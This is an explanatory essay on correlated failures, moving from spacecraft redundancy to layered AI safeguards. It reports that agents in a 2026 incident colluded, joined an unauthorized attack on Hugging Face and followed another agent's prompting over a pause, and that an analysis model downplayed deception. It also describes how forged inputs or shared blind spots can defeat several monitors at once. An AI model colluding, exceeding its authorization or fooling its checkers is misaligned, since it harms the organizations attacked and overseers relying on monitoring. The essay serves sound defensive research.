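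Spacecraft provide much less data, because few of them fly and failed parts often don't come back. Rutledge and Mosleh (1995), in *Dependent-failures in spacecraft*, used the plentiful records of in-flight anomalies on the Space Shuttle orbiter, whose failures engineers could analyse thoroughly after landing. They produced design guidelines and parameters for common-cause models of spacecraft, and revised the classification of root causes, defences and coupling factors (the shared features that let one cause reach several units). Their work gave analysts an alternative to nuclear data, but the parameters may not suit a capsule whose thrusters burn up after one mission, because technicians serviced the orbiter between flights.

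Because β is a share of failures, analysts can estimate it without knowing how many times the units worked, but they need a complete list of failures. If nobody records minor faults in single units, β will look too high. Estimates from small samples are also unreliable. Even if β is 0.1, a sample of ten failures will include no common-cause failure about 35% of the time.

NASA has therefore used both sources. In *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy*, Anderson, Stott and colleagues took a β of 3.09% from the NRC's data for an example valve that opens 95% of the time. A second valve would cut the chance of getting no flow from 5% to 0.25% if failures were independent, but only to 0.39% with common causes included. For electronics they used a β of 2.5% from the Shuttle's risk assessment. The Shuttle took decades of development to reach that level, they note, and a new vehicle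 might do worse.

Large groups of thrusters are especially difficult to model. Vehicles that visit the space station can have as many as 32, but the nuclear parameters NASA analysts used covered groups of six at most, so the analysts extended the trend to estimate the rest. They also had to identify which combinations of failures would disable the propulsion system, because losing two thrusters that do the same job can be worse than losing four that do different jobs.

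### Defences and what they block

Anderson and colleagues give designers three rules: make a common stress less likely, make redundant units respond differently to it, and make each unit more rugged. The heat example, in which the chance of losing both units starts at 0.5%, gives an idea of how much each rule could help.

- If the compartment overheats on 1% of missions instead of 2%, the risk halves to 0.25%.
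- If both units become more rugged, so that heat makes each fail with a chance of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the risk falls to 0.02%. A fivefold improvement in each unit cuts the joint risk about 25-fold, because both have to fail.
- If one unit has a different design that heat does not affect, the risk falls to about 0.001%.

The different design does best here because the example has only one danger and the designers know what it is. In practice they use several defences, which work against different kinds of failure:

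| Defence | Propagating failure | Common stress | Shared design fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Blocks fire, blast and debris | Helps if the stress is local | No help |
| Barriers | Block damage that they can withstand | Help against the stress they are built for | No help |
| Separate supplies | Block damage that spreads through pipes or wires | Help against surges and false commands | No help |
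| Different designs | Little help | Help if the designs have different weaknesses | Main defence |
| Staggered use | Little help | Helps against heat and wear from use | Delays the failure |
| Tests of the whole assembly | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |

Engineers can keep spares physically apart. Anderson and colleagues suggest running redundant cables along opposite sides of a vehicle, and Apollo 14's third oxygen tank was likewise kept apart from the other two. *Redundancy Killers* (1998), a paper on safety-critical systems, describes two physical links between failures. Damage can spread from one unit to another, or an outside event can hit both. Distance can block both links, provided the event is local, but it takes up room, and longer pipes and cables add weight.

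*Barriers* can help where there is no room to move spares apart. They include fire walls, check valves and vibration-isolating mounts. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, strong vibration makes the controller cards fail in every flight computer because none of the computers has an isolating mount. The vibration is the root cause and the unprotected mounting is the coupling factor, so changing either would help. But a wall that keeps a neighbour's heat away from a thruster may also trap the thruster's own heat, so designers may have to add a way out for it. Starliner's planned repairs include both a barrier and a path for heat to escape.

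*Separate supplies* of power, coolant, propellant and commands prevent one disturbance from reaching every unit. A false command did reach every unit in the space station's Russian computers. But a healthy supply then can't help a unit whose own has failed. A pipe between two tanks lets either one feed any engine, but it also lets a single leak drain both. A valve in the pipe allows sharing and can still isolate a leak, unless it sticks.

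*Different designs* are the main defence against a shared design fault. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers. Engineers must then develop and test a second design, and Anderson and colleagues warn that it also brings new ways to fail. Experiments with software have also shown that separate teams can make the same mistakes. For life support on long missions, Jones thinks a crew could need three, four or five different systems. To save money, one system that the crew could repair down to its small parts might replace two of them.

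The same idea applies to the people who look after the units. Anderson and colleagues suggest having different people inspect and maintain each redundant unit, so that one person's misunderstanding does not affect them all.

*Staggered use* means keeping some units switched off while others work, so that the idle units avoid heat and wear. In an example from NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, two valves are likely to fail together partly because they have the same duty cycle, or pattern of use. But switching a unit off does not remove its defects. *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability* (Jones, 2012) distinguishes between common events and common modes. A common event, such as a power surge, disables the units that are running but not a spare part in storage. In a common mode, units fail in the same way for the same reason, possibly at different times, so the stored part may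 also fail once the crew installs it.

The space station's life-support equipment has had common-cause failures. Jones (2016) concludes from this history that they are likely on a trip to Mars and will probably require design changes, because replacement parts would have the same weakness. Units can also deteriorate while idle, and the Shuttle's power units corroded between missions.

*Tests of the whole assembly* don't prevent failures themselves, but they can reveal a shared condition that designers have overlooked. Deliberately harsh test conditions help. In the heat example, engineers would need about 63 ordinary missions for an even chance of seeing a particular unit fail, but only one test in a hot compartment.

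Such tests are expensive because they need a nearly complete vehicle, or at least a complete section of one. They also can't measure rare joint failures directly, because showing with 95% confidence that two units fail together less than once in 1,000 missions would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a joint failure. Engineers therefore have to combine a few harsh tests with a model of how often harsh conditions occur in flight, and the resulting estimate can't be more reliable than the model.

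### When another spare does harm

Harden notes in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?* that weight, space, cost and schedule limit how many spares a spacecraft can carry. Adding parts can also make a system less reliable, especially one that must work on command but never start by accident.

Anderson and colleagues show this with their valve. Two valves on parallel paths protect against one sticking shut, but if either opens by accident, fluid gets through. To prevent that, a designer can put two valves in a row on each path, making four in all. Each path then works only if both of its valves open, so the protection against accidental flow makes it more likely that there will be no flow when it is needed. With common causes included, that chance rises from 0.39% with two valves to 1.05% with four, which is still lower than the 5% for a single valve.

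NASA faced this problem when it planned fire suppression for the space station. The first design piped carbon dioxide from a central tank to each powered equipment rack. NASA's rules required that the system still put out a fire after one failure, and that no single failure release the gas, which could suffocate the crew. To meet both requirements, each rack would have needed four valves, and NASA rejected the design as too complex and expensive. It instead gave the crew a portable extinguisher that fits a port on the front of each rack. This is much simpler, but somebody has to be there to use it, and Anderson and colleagues were not sure it was the best solution.

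They also describe two studies for Ares I, a crew rocket that NASA later cancelled. One compared ways of controlling the main propellant valves. A single three-way control valve was less likely to fail than the planned set of eight two-way valves, even though the set could survive one failure and the single valve had no fault tolerance. A designer who counts only spares can therefore improve fault tolerance while making the system less reliable.

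The other study compared four parallel sets of flight electronics with three. A fourth set would have let the rocket survive a second fault, but common-cause failures made the gain in reliability negligible, so NASA approved the design with three. The electronics would cause the loss of about one mission in 15,000 with the Shuttle's β of 2.5%, or one in 7,200 with a β of 10%. Meeting the original target of one in 20,000 required a β of about 1%, which may not have been achievable. But the study assumed a risk of one in 500 for the rest of the rocket, so even with a β of 10%, the electronics would have added only about 7% to that risk.

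NASA's rules leave some room for such judgments. The requirements quoted in NASA (2022) base both the level of fault tolerance and the choice between similar and dissimilar spares on an analysis of the design and its hazards.

The political scientist Scott Sagan makes a broader objection. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to add guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could produce less security, for three reasons:

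- Common-mode error: one mistake or one bad actor can defeat the whole force, and each new guard might be a traitor.
- Social shirking: guards may become less careful because they expect their colleagues to notice a problem.
- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected may take greater risks.

Spacecraft programmes have had similar problems. NASA and Boeing relied on each other during Starliner's development, which resembles shirking. Challenger's managers trusted a second O-ring, which resembles overcompensation.

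Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's argument by simulating a simple security system as guards were added. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. This shows that the argument is coherent, but a simulation can't show how often real spares do more harm than good.

The objection is much stronger against later spares than against the first. Suppose that each unit in the beta-factor example also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire that destroys every unit. With one unit, the total risk of losing the function is about 0.0101. A second unit cuts that risk nearly eightfold, to 0.00128. A third raises it slightly, to 0.00130, because the added fire risk outweighs the small extra protection. The second unit would do more harm than good only if the fire risk per unit were almost 90 times higher.

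False confidence is harder to calculate, but better estimates can reduce it. If one event could destroy several units, designers can count them as one, as NASA's fault containment regions require. Flight controllers can treat the first failure as evidence about the remaining units. In the heat example, controllers who have lost one unit should plan for a 46% chance of losing its spare, even though that spare fails on only about 1% of missions.

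## What could count as a shared environment for AI safeguards?

AI safeguards often share a model, documents, software or an idea about AI, much as spacecraft parts can share a compartment. One cause could defeat several safeguards through any of the things they share.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read invoices and emails and propose payments to suppliers. An input filter screens the text before the agent sees it, a second model checks each proposed payment, and a human reviewer approves the large ones. A large fraud succeeds only if the filter lets the false text in, the agent proposes the payment, and both the second model and the reviewer approve it. That should be rare if the four fail independently, but much more common if the same frauds get past all of them.

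| What the components share | Closest route to joint failure | Nearest spacecraft case |
|---|---|---|
| Base model or training data | Shared design fault | Cracked injector stems in the Shuttle's power units |
| Deployment context | Common stress, sometimes propagating failure | Heat in Starliner's doghouses |
| Hosting, power or software supply | Any of the three | The false "off" command to the station's computers |
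| Assumption behind several techniques | Shared design fault, even in different designs | Challenger's O-rings, which both relied on the joint staying closed |

The AI authors did not make the pairings with spacecraft or the sorting by route; they draw on other fields. Dung and Mai mention nuclear plants, which need surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable equipment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes researchers who look to nuclear power for lessons on managing risk, assigning liability and reporting incidents. Other authors borrow from software engineering, accounting, farming and ecology.

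### A shared base model or training data

Suppose the agent and the checker are the same base model with different instructions, and that model learned in training to accept any invoice with a valid order number. The agent proposes the fraudulent payment, and the checker approves it for the same reason. If the filter is also built from that model, it may let the invoice through too.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes this argument about software that AI models write, defend and test. If a model tends to produce a certain flaw, it probably gives that flaw a low chance of being wrong, so a checker built from the same model tends not to flag it. The chance that the agent makes a mistake and the checker misses it is

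(agent's average error rate × checker's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two rates rise and fall together from task to task. It plays the same role as the variance in the hot-compartment calculation, but the two units can differ.

As an illustration, suppose that 5% of tasks are hard. The agent makes a serious mistake on 20% of the hard tasks and 1% of the rest. The checker misses 60% of mistakes on hard tasks and 5% of mistakes on the rest. Multiplying the averages gives 0.0195 × 0.0775, or about 0.0015. The true figure is

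(0.05 × 0.2 × 0.6) + (0.95 × 0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0065

which is about four times as high.

Unrelated models would have some of this problem too, because some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem takes that point from the software experiments in which separate teams made the same mistakes. A common model adds to the problem because the agent and the checker also treat the same things as normal. Ghanem treats the claim that models in all three software roles fail together as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured all three at once.

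An agent and a checker bought from different companies may still fail together, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that counting providers or model families is a poor way to predict whether a group of agents will fail together. They borrow the idea of response diversity from ecology, where several species that do the same job protect that job only if they react differently to a shock. Spacecraft designers follow a similar rule when they choose redundant units that respond differently to a common stress.

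The broader worry about common models is called algorithmic monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a common algorithm can do harm even without a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly mild conditions, at some level of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but the two together would hire better people if both used human evaluators. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would often get the evaluator's first choice, who is better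 on average than a second choice.

This result depends on two firms competing for the same people, so it doesn't carry over to safeguards that check the same payment. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant to safeguards. It tested whether systems with common components fail the same people more often. Its measure is the rate at which every system fails the same person, divided by the product of the systems' individual failure rates. If two systems each fail one person in 100 and both fail the same one person in 1,000, the measure is 10. Common training data reliably made failures coincide more. A common base model gave mixed results, which depended on how developers adapted it to each task. The models were much smaller than today's, but the mixed results are a reason not to treat a common base model as proof of common failure.

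Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the critics have overstated the problem. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, one hiring algorithm leaves no more people jobless than many different ones would. This argument doesn't apply to safeguards, because the number of harmful actions that get past them isn't fixed. Their other main point in favor of monoculture, that faults may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many, applies better. They also accept that a variety of algorithms gives better information than a single one of similar quality, though a single algorithm that combined them all could do at least as well. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), standard training often fails to produce this variety without deliberate effort.

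A base model shared by the agent and the checker differs from a shared compartment, because moving a unit out of a compartment ends the compartment's effect on it, while a blind spot stays with the model. The company could run the checker in another data centre and the blind spot would remain, just as moving the Shuttle's power units further apart would not have prevented their cracks. A tester could also find the blind spot by giving one copy of the model an invoice that triggers it, whereas Starliner's testers could not find the heat of neighbouring engines by firing one thruster alone.

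Faults can also propagate between models during development, because developers sometimes train one model on another's output. By the time both are in use, each has its own copy of the defect, so protecting one from the other no longer helps.

### A shared deployment context

Suppose that the filter, the agent and the checker use unrelated models, and a fraudster forges an email that changes a supplier's bank details. The filter finds nothing odd. The agent proposes the payment, the checker confirms that it matches the email, and the reviewer reads the same email and agrees. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) gives a similar example, in which three AI judges that read one document are "one monitor counted three times". NASA's designers likewise count parts as one when a single fault can reach all of them.

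The forged email resembles the heat that Starliner's thrusters shared. No component has damaged another, and none needs to have a defect. They would all work normally with a genuine email, much as most of the thrusters did once they had cooled. Testing the checker by itself on reliable records would not reveal the danger. The forgery affects only components that rely on the email, so a checker that compared the bank details with the company's own records could catch the fraud even if it ran on the same base model as the agent.

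Unlike heat, a fraudster can study the safeguards and write emails to get past them. The hot-compartment calculation relied on knowing that the compartment overheats on 2% of missions, but the rate of forged emails is not stable and may rise as soon as one of them works.

The human reviewer is not a copy of any model, which is an advantage. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies ideas about redundancy from safety-critical engineering to a person working with an AI system, and argues that even an imperfect AI can catch lapses of human attention as long as the two tend to make different mistakes. But a reviewer who sees the checker's verdict first may adopt it. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a pair, one that a badly organized review can destroy. A wrong verdict that misleads the reviewer is a propagating failure, because the checker's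 mistake has caused the reviewer's.

Failures can also spread between agents. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages through a software package service they all used. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that recognized a step as unauthorized and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to.

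All or nearly all of the attacking agents ran on one of two OpenAI models, so a tendency in those models probably contributed. But some agents that found the messages refused to take part. A common model and a common message board made joint failure more likely but not certain, as heat did in the example of the two units in a compartment.

### Blind spots that need a trigger

Zanolini's paper, which borrows its theory from distributed computing, illustrates the difference between sharing a model and sharing a document. It arranges nine checkers in a grid, one for each combination of three model families and three sources of evidence. Text that exploits a weakness in one model family fools a row of three checkers, and a forged source fools a column of three. An attacker who does both fools five checkers, since the row and column share one, and five of nine votes is a majority.

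When Zanolini tested real models on payments, the results fitted the grid only in part. Frauds that worked reliably did follow the columns, affecting only the checkers that read the doctored source. But misleading notes attached to a payment could make checkers block honest payments whatever source of evidence they used, because every checker read the notes. The effect depended on the model's own resistance, and the most resistant models ignored the notes. Hiding the notes almost removed the effect. The notes were therefore a common stress that acted through a weakness in the models.

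Whether a blind spot causes harm probably often depends to some degree on the environment. A model that misreads an unusual date format has a defect, but the defect does no harm at a company whose suppliers never use that format. Similarly, the design of Starliner's valve seals did not hold the Teflon firmly, which mattered more when the valves got hot. Most joint failures need both a weakness and something that exposes it, so arguing about which is the "real" cause may not be useful.

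It is more useful to ask which single change would have prevented the joint failure. A second source of evidence would have helped with the forged email, but a different model probably would not have, because nothing in the email looked wrong. For the order-number blind spot, a different model would have helped and a second copy of the invoice would not. Either change would have worked for Zanolini's notes, so both labels fit.

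METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident is a harder case. The records were so long that the investigators had AI agents analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol often took the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and at least one of its analyses made deceptive behaviour look more innocent than it was. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule it out. The bias may have come from using the same model, from the persuasive text in the records, or from poor judgment. Repeating the analysis with an unrelated model would help separate these explanations.

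Ghanem puts model and context in a single category, "shared generative substrate", which covers six things that two components can have in common: training data, model ancestry, training procedure, tools and context, checking method, and checking standard. This category works well for measuring how often two components fail together, because the measurement doesn't depend on the cause. It is less helpful for repairs, since new training data won't correct a forged email.

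### Shared hosting, power or software supply

The agent, filter and checker may all run in one data centre or reach their models through the same software. LiteLLM, for example, is a software library that gives developers a single interface to many language models. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it that stole passwords and access keys, according to Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands*. The attack affected more than 2,500 organizations, according to the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026). An agent and a checker with unrelated base models could both have depended on the library, although this was not an attack on safeguards.

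This kind of sharing can follow any of the three routes. A power cut is a common stress. An attacker who enters through the filter and then takes over the checker causes a propagating failure. A malicious update that every component installs is a shared design fault, because it puts the same defect into each of them.

A total outage is often less dangerous for an AI system than for a spacecraft. A capsule needs working thrusters to get home, but if an outage stops both a payment agent and its checker, the company just pays its suppliers late. An outage is dangerous when it stops only the checker and the system treats a missing response as approval. So it may be safer for the agent and its checker to share a power supply. This would not apply to an agent that controls something that must keep running, such as a hospital's ventilators.

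The July incident included an outage of this general kind. OpenAI reports that heavy use by agents took down the package service a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had overloaded a service they all needed, much as Starliner's thrusters heated one another's surroundings by firing. But OpenAI had not been running its monitors of the agents' reasoning on those tests, so this was not a case of safeguards failing together. A corrupted checker that still appears to work would be worse than an outage, because nobody would know to stop the agent.

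### A shared assumption

Safeguards with different models, evidence and suppliers can still rely on the same assumption. Suppose the company's payment policy does not require anyone to confirm a change of bank details. The filter, agent, checker and reviewer could all follow it correctly, and the company could still pay the fraudster. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) traced many joint failures of AI-written programs to hard or ambiguous parts of their shared specification.

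A faulty assumption is like a shared design fault, except that the fault is in the reasoning behind the parts. Using different designs is normally the main defence against a shared design fault, but it may not help if they all rely on the same assumption. On Challenger, a second O-ring made of another material would still have relied on the joint staying closed.

The concern is not new in AI safety. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommended several layers of safety measures but warned that measures with uncorrelated failures might be hard to find, because many problems with that training method also affect others. Dung and Mai examined the question technique by technique. They chose seven ways to make AI systems safe:

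- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from another model, which follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model under a weaker supervisor.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
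- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the results.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

They then listed seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, and judged from theory and published research which techniques each one affects:

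| Failure mode | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
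| Training on one narrow bad behaviour causes wider misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Lessons from safety training generalize dangerously | All except Scientist AI | None |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share five of the seven failure modes. They also fit most easily into current training. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer failure modes but cost more money or reduce performance. Debate and representation engineering have mostly different weaknesses, so they would leave few gaps if developers could combine them.

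Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are debatable. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as prone to neither. The table also can't show how strongly failures are linked. It would look the same whether a sudden jump in capabilities gave each of three techniques a 50% chance of failing or a 99% chance. If each technique fails independently of the others once the jump happens, all three fail in 12.5% of such jumps in the first case and about 97% in the second.

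The failure modes also differ in how they could make safeguards fail together. Collusion is closest to a propagating failure, since one system draws another into misbehaving. A sudden jump in capabilities is more like a common stress. The belief that judging work is easier than doing it is a shared assumption, and safeguards outside the table also rely on it. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, which covers much of what the checker does in the payment system, but a checker and a human reviewer both depend on this assumption. It is fairly safe for invoices, because a reviewer can phone the supplier, but much less safe when an agent writes thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, because finding a subtle flaw can take as much skill as writing the program.

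## How often do AI models and safeguards fail together?

Researchers have measured how often errors coincide in many AI systems. Most studies tested models on exam questions or programming problems, and only a few tested safeguards. Language models' errors were usually correlated, meaning they coincided more often than independent errors would. When fixed rules were paired with an AI judge, their errors were much closer to independent.

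### The same wrong answers

Public leaderboards are convenient for studying shared errors because many models answer the same multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two leaderboards, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

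On the leaderboard with 71 models, every question had three wrong answers, so two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong answers, random picks would match 13% of the time, but the average pair matched 42%.

Models matched more often if they came from the same company or shared a base architecture, but on the leaderboard with 349 models each of these factors added only 7 or 8 percentage points. More accurate models also matched more often, even if they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the models. Comparing the two models' answers would have revealed almost none of these shared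 errors.

The 60% figure is the share of joint errors in which both models give the same wrong answer, not the chance that a second model fails when the first has failed. Matching errors matter most when a system compares outputs, because two checkers with the same wrong answer seem to confirm each other, while a disagreement may alert somebody. Random picking is a low baseline for judging the figure. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably match more than a third of the time.

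A third test was closer to practical use. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, then simulated firms that interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have been rejected by all 20 (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). Part of the difference is reasonable, because some résumés are a poor fit for the job.

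They also studied models marking other models' answers, which is closer to what a safeguard does. They used the judging model's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted any mistake it shared with them, and it often overrated models from its own company the most. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked them wrong on questions that they had answered correctly and it had not.

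### Judges that favour similar models

Simple agreement is a poor measure of how similar two accurate models are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. They therefore have the same result on 82% of questions without having anything in common. A fairer measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

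(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models had the same result on 91% of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of this score that also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

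They used it to study nine AI judges, which had no answer key when they marked other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

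A judge may also favour similar models because they are more accurate. The correlation between similarity and the judge's marks averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. These judges looked for wrong answers, not harmful behaviour, so the result is only indirect evidence about monitors.

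In weak-to-strong training, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved most on tasks where it and its weaker supervisor had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues controlled for the gap in accuracy between the models, but it remained statistically significant.

Their most worrying result is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. If the trend continues, AI checkers could become less independent just as people come to need them more, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder for a person to find. But every model in the comparison dates from before February 2025, and the trend may not extend to today's leading models, which are far more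 capable.

### Traits passed through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a strange way for one model to pick up a trait from another's output, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it write sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything else, then use the rest to train a "student" that starts as the same base model. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says a cat.

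The numbers contain no references to cats, so a person or filter checking the training data would find nothing wrong. If a harmful tendency could pass between models this way, an agent and its checker might both have it even if their developers had inspected every line of the data.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They worked mainly with two small open models and repeated most experiments six times. The effect depended on LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of adjustable numbers. The effect was weak or absent when that set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. A third model, Llama 3.1, never showed it.

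The student's answers also depended on the instruction at the start of the test. In one experiment, training raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to 50%, but only if the test began with the same standard instruction as the training. Without that instruction, the share was 13%. A trait passed on this way could therefore go unnoticed in a test and appear in use, or appear in a test but not in use.

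Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. They used a training service whose methods OpenAI does not publish, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies. None of these experiments involved safeguards. The results make it plausible that a checker could inherit a fault through data that looks clean, but do not show that this is common.

### Programs written separately

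Software engineers worried about shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of whether they do.

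Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program to decide from radar readings whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the rates observed, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

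About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to recognize when three points lay on a straight line. Such points can form either of two angles, and more than one student checked for only one of them. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone, or that testing might remove individual slips and leave the common misunderstandings behind. They did not blame the instructions, which they had corrected with the help of an earlier experiment.

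Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single small program. They said it showed that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters still objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that these critics had misdescribed their work.

Forty years later, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original instructions to five coding agents, which used 23 models in total, and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests and were then run on a million more. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

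That is 3.7 times the prediction, compared with ten times for the students. The ratios are not a good way to compare people with AI, because the prediction depends heavily on the worst programs, and one of the AI programs failed 10,469 times. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, there were 419 joint failures, compared with a prediction of fewer than three.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The instructions required the smallest circle that could enclose three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be enormous when the points are almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' agents, but not in those written by OpenAI's Codex.

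Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed 419 times. Voting eliminates a mistake that only one member makes, but two members that share the circle mistake outvote the third. The averages are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs having that mistake.

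The experiment used one programming task and one program from each combination of agent, model and language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 contest problems, with 12 models, five languages and three styles of instruction. It left out problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal much about shared failures, as well as programs that failed three basic tests.

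Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the programming language helped less than changing the model, and changing the instructions made almost no difference.

In this study the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, the opposite of the trend Kim, Goel and their colleagues found. The type of task may explain the difference. A multiple-choice question offers only a few tempting wrong answers, and capable models may all choose the most tempting one, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. Nogueira and colleagues also used mostly small or older models, so it is unclear whether the best current models are becoming more alike in their mistakes.

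### Questions that are hard for everyone

In all these studies, it is difficult to tell whether two models failed on the same question because they share a weakness or just because the question is hard.

Suppose that 20% of questions are hard, and that two unrelated models each get half of the hard ones wrong and never miss an easy one. Each model is wrong on 10% of all questions. Both are wrong on 5% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), five times the 1% predicted by multiplying their individual error rates, even though they fail independently on any particular question. The same arithmetic applies to two spacecraft units in a compartment that sometimes overheats.

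Correcting for accuracy does not remove the problem. The two models have the same result on 90% of questions, and would on 82% if their errors were independent, so the formula for agreement beyond chance gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This apparently strong resemblance comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions.

Researchers have tried to account for difficulty in several ways. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains their trend. Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, separately from ordinary tests. Failures overlapped significantly in 66% of program pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases. However, each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, which by itself makes an overlap easier to detect.

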